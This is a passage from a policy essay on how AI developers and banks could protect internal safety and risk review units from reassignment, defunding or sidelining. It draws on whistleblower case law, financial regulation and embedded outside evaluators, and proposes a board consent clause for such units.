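OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has stronger powers. It can require additional safeguards and halt the release of a model, according to a statement by Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general. In October 2025 she and California's attorney general agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring in return for several commitments. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, and its chair may attend meetings of the company's board but is not a member of it. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's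 mission, not shareholders' profits.

These terms would make it difficult for the chief executive to release a model after the committee objects. But they are not known to guarantee the committee its own staff, so much of its evidence presumably comes from employees whom executives can reassign.

### When a reassignment is unlawful retaliation

US law treats some reassignments as unlawful retaliation even if the employee's pay stays the same. In *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), a railway moved a forklift operator, Sheila White, to dirtier and harder work on the tracks after she complained of sex discrimination. The Supreme Court held that an employer's action is retaliatory if it might well discourage a reasonable worker from complaining. Not every transfer meets this test, but White's did, partly because the forklift job was easier and more prestigious. Courts have since applied the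 test to whistleblowers under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A chief risk officer moved to a powerless advisory post would have a better case than one moved to an equally senior job.

Connecting the transfer to the complaint is often the harder part. The Supreme Court made this easier in *Murray v. UBS* (2024). Trevor Murray was an analyst who had to certify that his published reports reflected his own views. He complained that colleagues on the trading desk were pressing him to slant them. His manager suggested dismissing him or moving him to a post without certification duties, and UBS dismissed him. The court held that a whistleblower has to show only that the complaint contributed to the employer's action, and does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. The employer then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the complaint. The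 same standard would have applied if UBS had transferred Murray and he had shown that the transfer harmed him.

SB 53 uses a similar burden of proof and protects employees of AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the authorities or a manager. Ordinary review work can fall outside this protection. For example, a tester who writes that the results are inconclusive and asks for two more weeks has not clearly reported a specific danger.

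Retaliation law also protects reviewers better than it protects their work. A court may award money or order the employer to give the job back, but by then the product under review may have been on sale for years. If a company dissolves a team of 30 after one member complains, it can point to the other 29 as evidence that the complaint did not affect the decision.

### Evaluators inside the companies

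One advantage of the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI let in in late 2026 is that an AI developer's executives cannot reassign people who work for another organization. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

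OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

Evaluators who spend months in a company could notice that a review team has lost half its staff or that the company has skipped a model's review. That depends on their scope, and a group that studies a model's internal workings may have no reason to see the compute budget. Their position is also less secure than a bank examiner's, because an examiner has a legal right to be there while these evaluators depend on an agreement with the company they are assessing. They can publish a warning but are not known to have any power to stop a release.

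### How strictly regulators enforce the rules

Rules that require a specific approval are easy to enforce. The news site Delano reported that Luxembourg's financial regulator fined RBC Investor Services €120,000 for dismissing its chief risk officer without the board's prior approval. The breach was the missing approval, so the regulator didn't need to establish why the bank dismissed the officer. A duty to provide sufficient staff is much harder to enforce because the regulator has to decide how many people are enough.

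Under the EU directive, member states must allow fines of up to 10 percent of annual net turnover for a bank that lacks the required governance arrangements. They must also allow daily payments of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover while a breach continues. Daily payments suit sidelining better than a single fine because they give the bank a reason to restore the powers or resources it took from the reviewer.

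In the United States, regulators are becoming less strict. The OCC (2025) proposed raising the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion in assets. According to Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026), this would reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to eight. As of September 1, the OCC (2026) had not listed the change among its final rules.

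In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC also finalized standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks (Sanneh 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* adds that the regulators want less attention to process and documentation. A weakened risk department is a problem of process until the bank loses money, so examiners may now find it harder to object before then, although they may well have spent too much time on paperwork under the old standards.

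### A clause that covers the whole function

A company that wanted to protect a review unit as well as its head could adopt a clause such as this one:

1. The board's safety committee keeps a schedule of the unit's reporting line, staff, experienced staff, budget, compute and access to information, and of the decisions that need its review.
2. Without the committee's written consent, nobody may remove or reassign the head of the unit, change its reporting line, let any resource fall more than 10 percent below the schedule, restrict its access, or approve a listed decision by another route.
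3. The committee hears the head of the unit without executives present, decides within 30 days and publishes its decision.
4. A change without consent has no effect, and no listed decision may go ahead until the company has reversed the change.
5. The chief executive may make an urgent change for up to 14 days to deal with a security threat.
6. The committee updates the schedule every year and may replace the head for poor work.

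Suppose an AI developer's schedule gives the unit 40 staff, 15 of them with at least five years' experience, and 100 units of compute a quarter. Two months before a major release, the chief executive announces a reorganization. Twelve reviewers will join product teams, and the other 28 will report to the head of research. The unit will have to request compute from a shared pool.

The transfers need consent because they would leave the unit with 28 people, and the clause requires at least 36. The new reporting line also needs consent, and the pool breaks the clause if it leaves the unit with less than 90 units of compute in a quarter. The committee could accept part of the plan, for example by letting the twelve reviewers sit with the product teams but still answer to the head of the unit. They would then see problems early, which is the main argument for integration, without reporting to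 the people they review.

If the chief executive went ahead without consent, the release would have to wait. The delay would hurt the executive's project, whereas in the German case it hurt LH, the protected officer.

The clause measures cuts against the schedule because a limit of 10 percent a year would let the unit shrink from 40 people to 29 in three years without a vote. It sets a separate figure for experienced staff because management could otherwise replace ten senior reviewers with ten graduates, leaving the unit with 40 people but only five experienced ones.

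The clause would not prevent some problems. If the company tripled its number of releases, each reviewer would have three times as much work until the committee updated the schedule. The committee might also approve whatever the chief executive proposed, or the head of the unit might agree with the plan and raise no objection.

### Objections to such rules

Rules like these can preserve a bad structure. Davies reports in *Reporting for duty*, a 2008 article, that UBS wrote down $37.5 billion on subprime-related investments and partly blamed the division between the units that watched market risk and credit risk. The bank then combined them. A rule that protected each unit separately would have made this harder. Requiring consent is less rigid than forbidding change, and a deadline prevents the committee from blocking a proposal by ignoring it. But directors may still refuse a sensible reorganization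 because they fear blame if it goes wrong. The schedule should therefore list what a review needs and leave the rest of the organization chart to management.

These rules can also protect a poor reviewer. *X-FAB Dresden* (2023) concerned the German data protection officer who also chaired a works council. The EU court held that national law may not keep an officer in the post if a conflict of interest prevents independent work. The illustrative clause protects the unit's resources separately from its head, so the committee can replace a weak head without shrinking the unit. The committee would still have to judge whether the head was weak or merely inconvenient, and much of the evidence would come from executives, as it did in the appraisals of Lehman's risk chief.

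Companies may comply only on paper. The European Banking Federation, an industry group, warned that detailed governance guidelines could push banks to produce documents for supervisors' checklists instead of arrangements that suit them. Even real spending does not guarantee competence. Kevin Buehler of the consulting firm McKinsey told Davies that most financial institutions had spent substantial sums on risk management before the crisis, and that more resources do not necessarily produce better decisions.

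The same doubt applies to reporting lines. Goldman Sachs had written down only $3 billion on subprime mortgages, even though its head of risk reported to the finance chief. Lehman failed within months of moving its risk chief directly under the chief executive.

These examples are good evidence that resources and reporting lines are not enough, but they do not show that a reviewer can do without them. Even a skilled reviewer will miss a problem if they never receive the files, though having the files doesn't guarantee that an unskilled reviewer will find it. A company can check competence separately by having outsiders repeat a sample of reviews, or by planting known flaws to see whether the unit finds them.

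Disclosure might work better than a consent requirement. A company that had to announce within a week a 30 percent cut to its review unit would have to explain the cut to investors, regulators and its own staff. Executives could still reorganize quickly for good reasons, and the rule would not depend on brave directors. But disclosure works only if someone outside the company reads the announcement and has the power to respond. Companies reorganize so often that readers may ignore most notices, and a notice published 30 days later is useless if the product went on sale in the first week. A company could therefore disclose small changes promptly and require consent for any that affect a review already under way.
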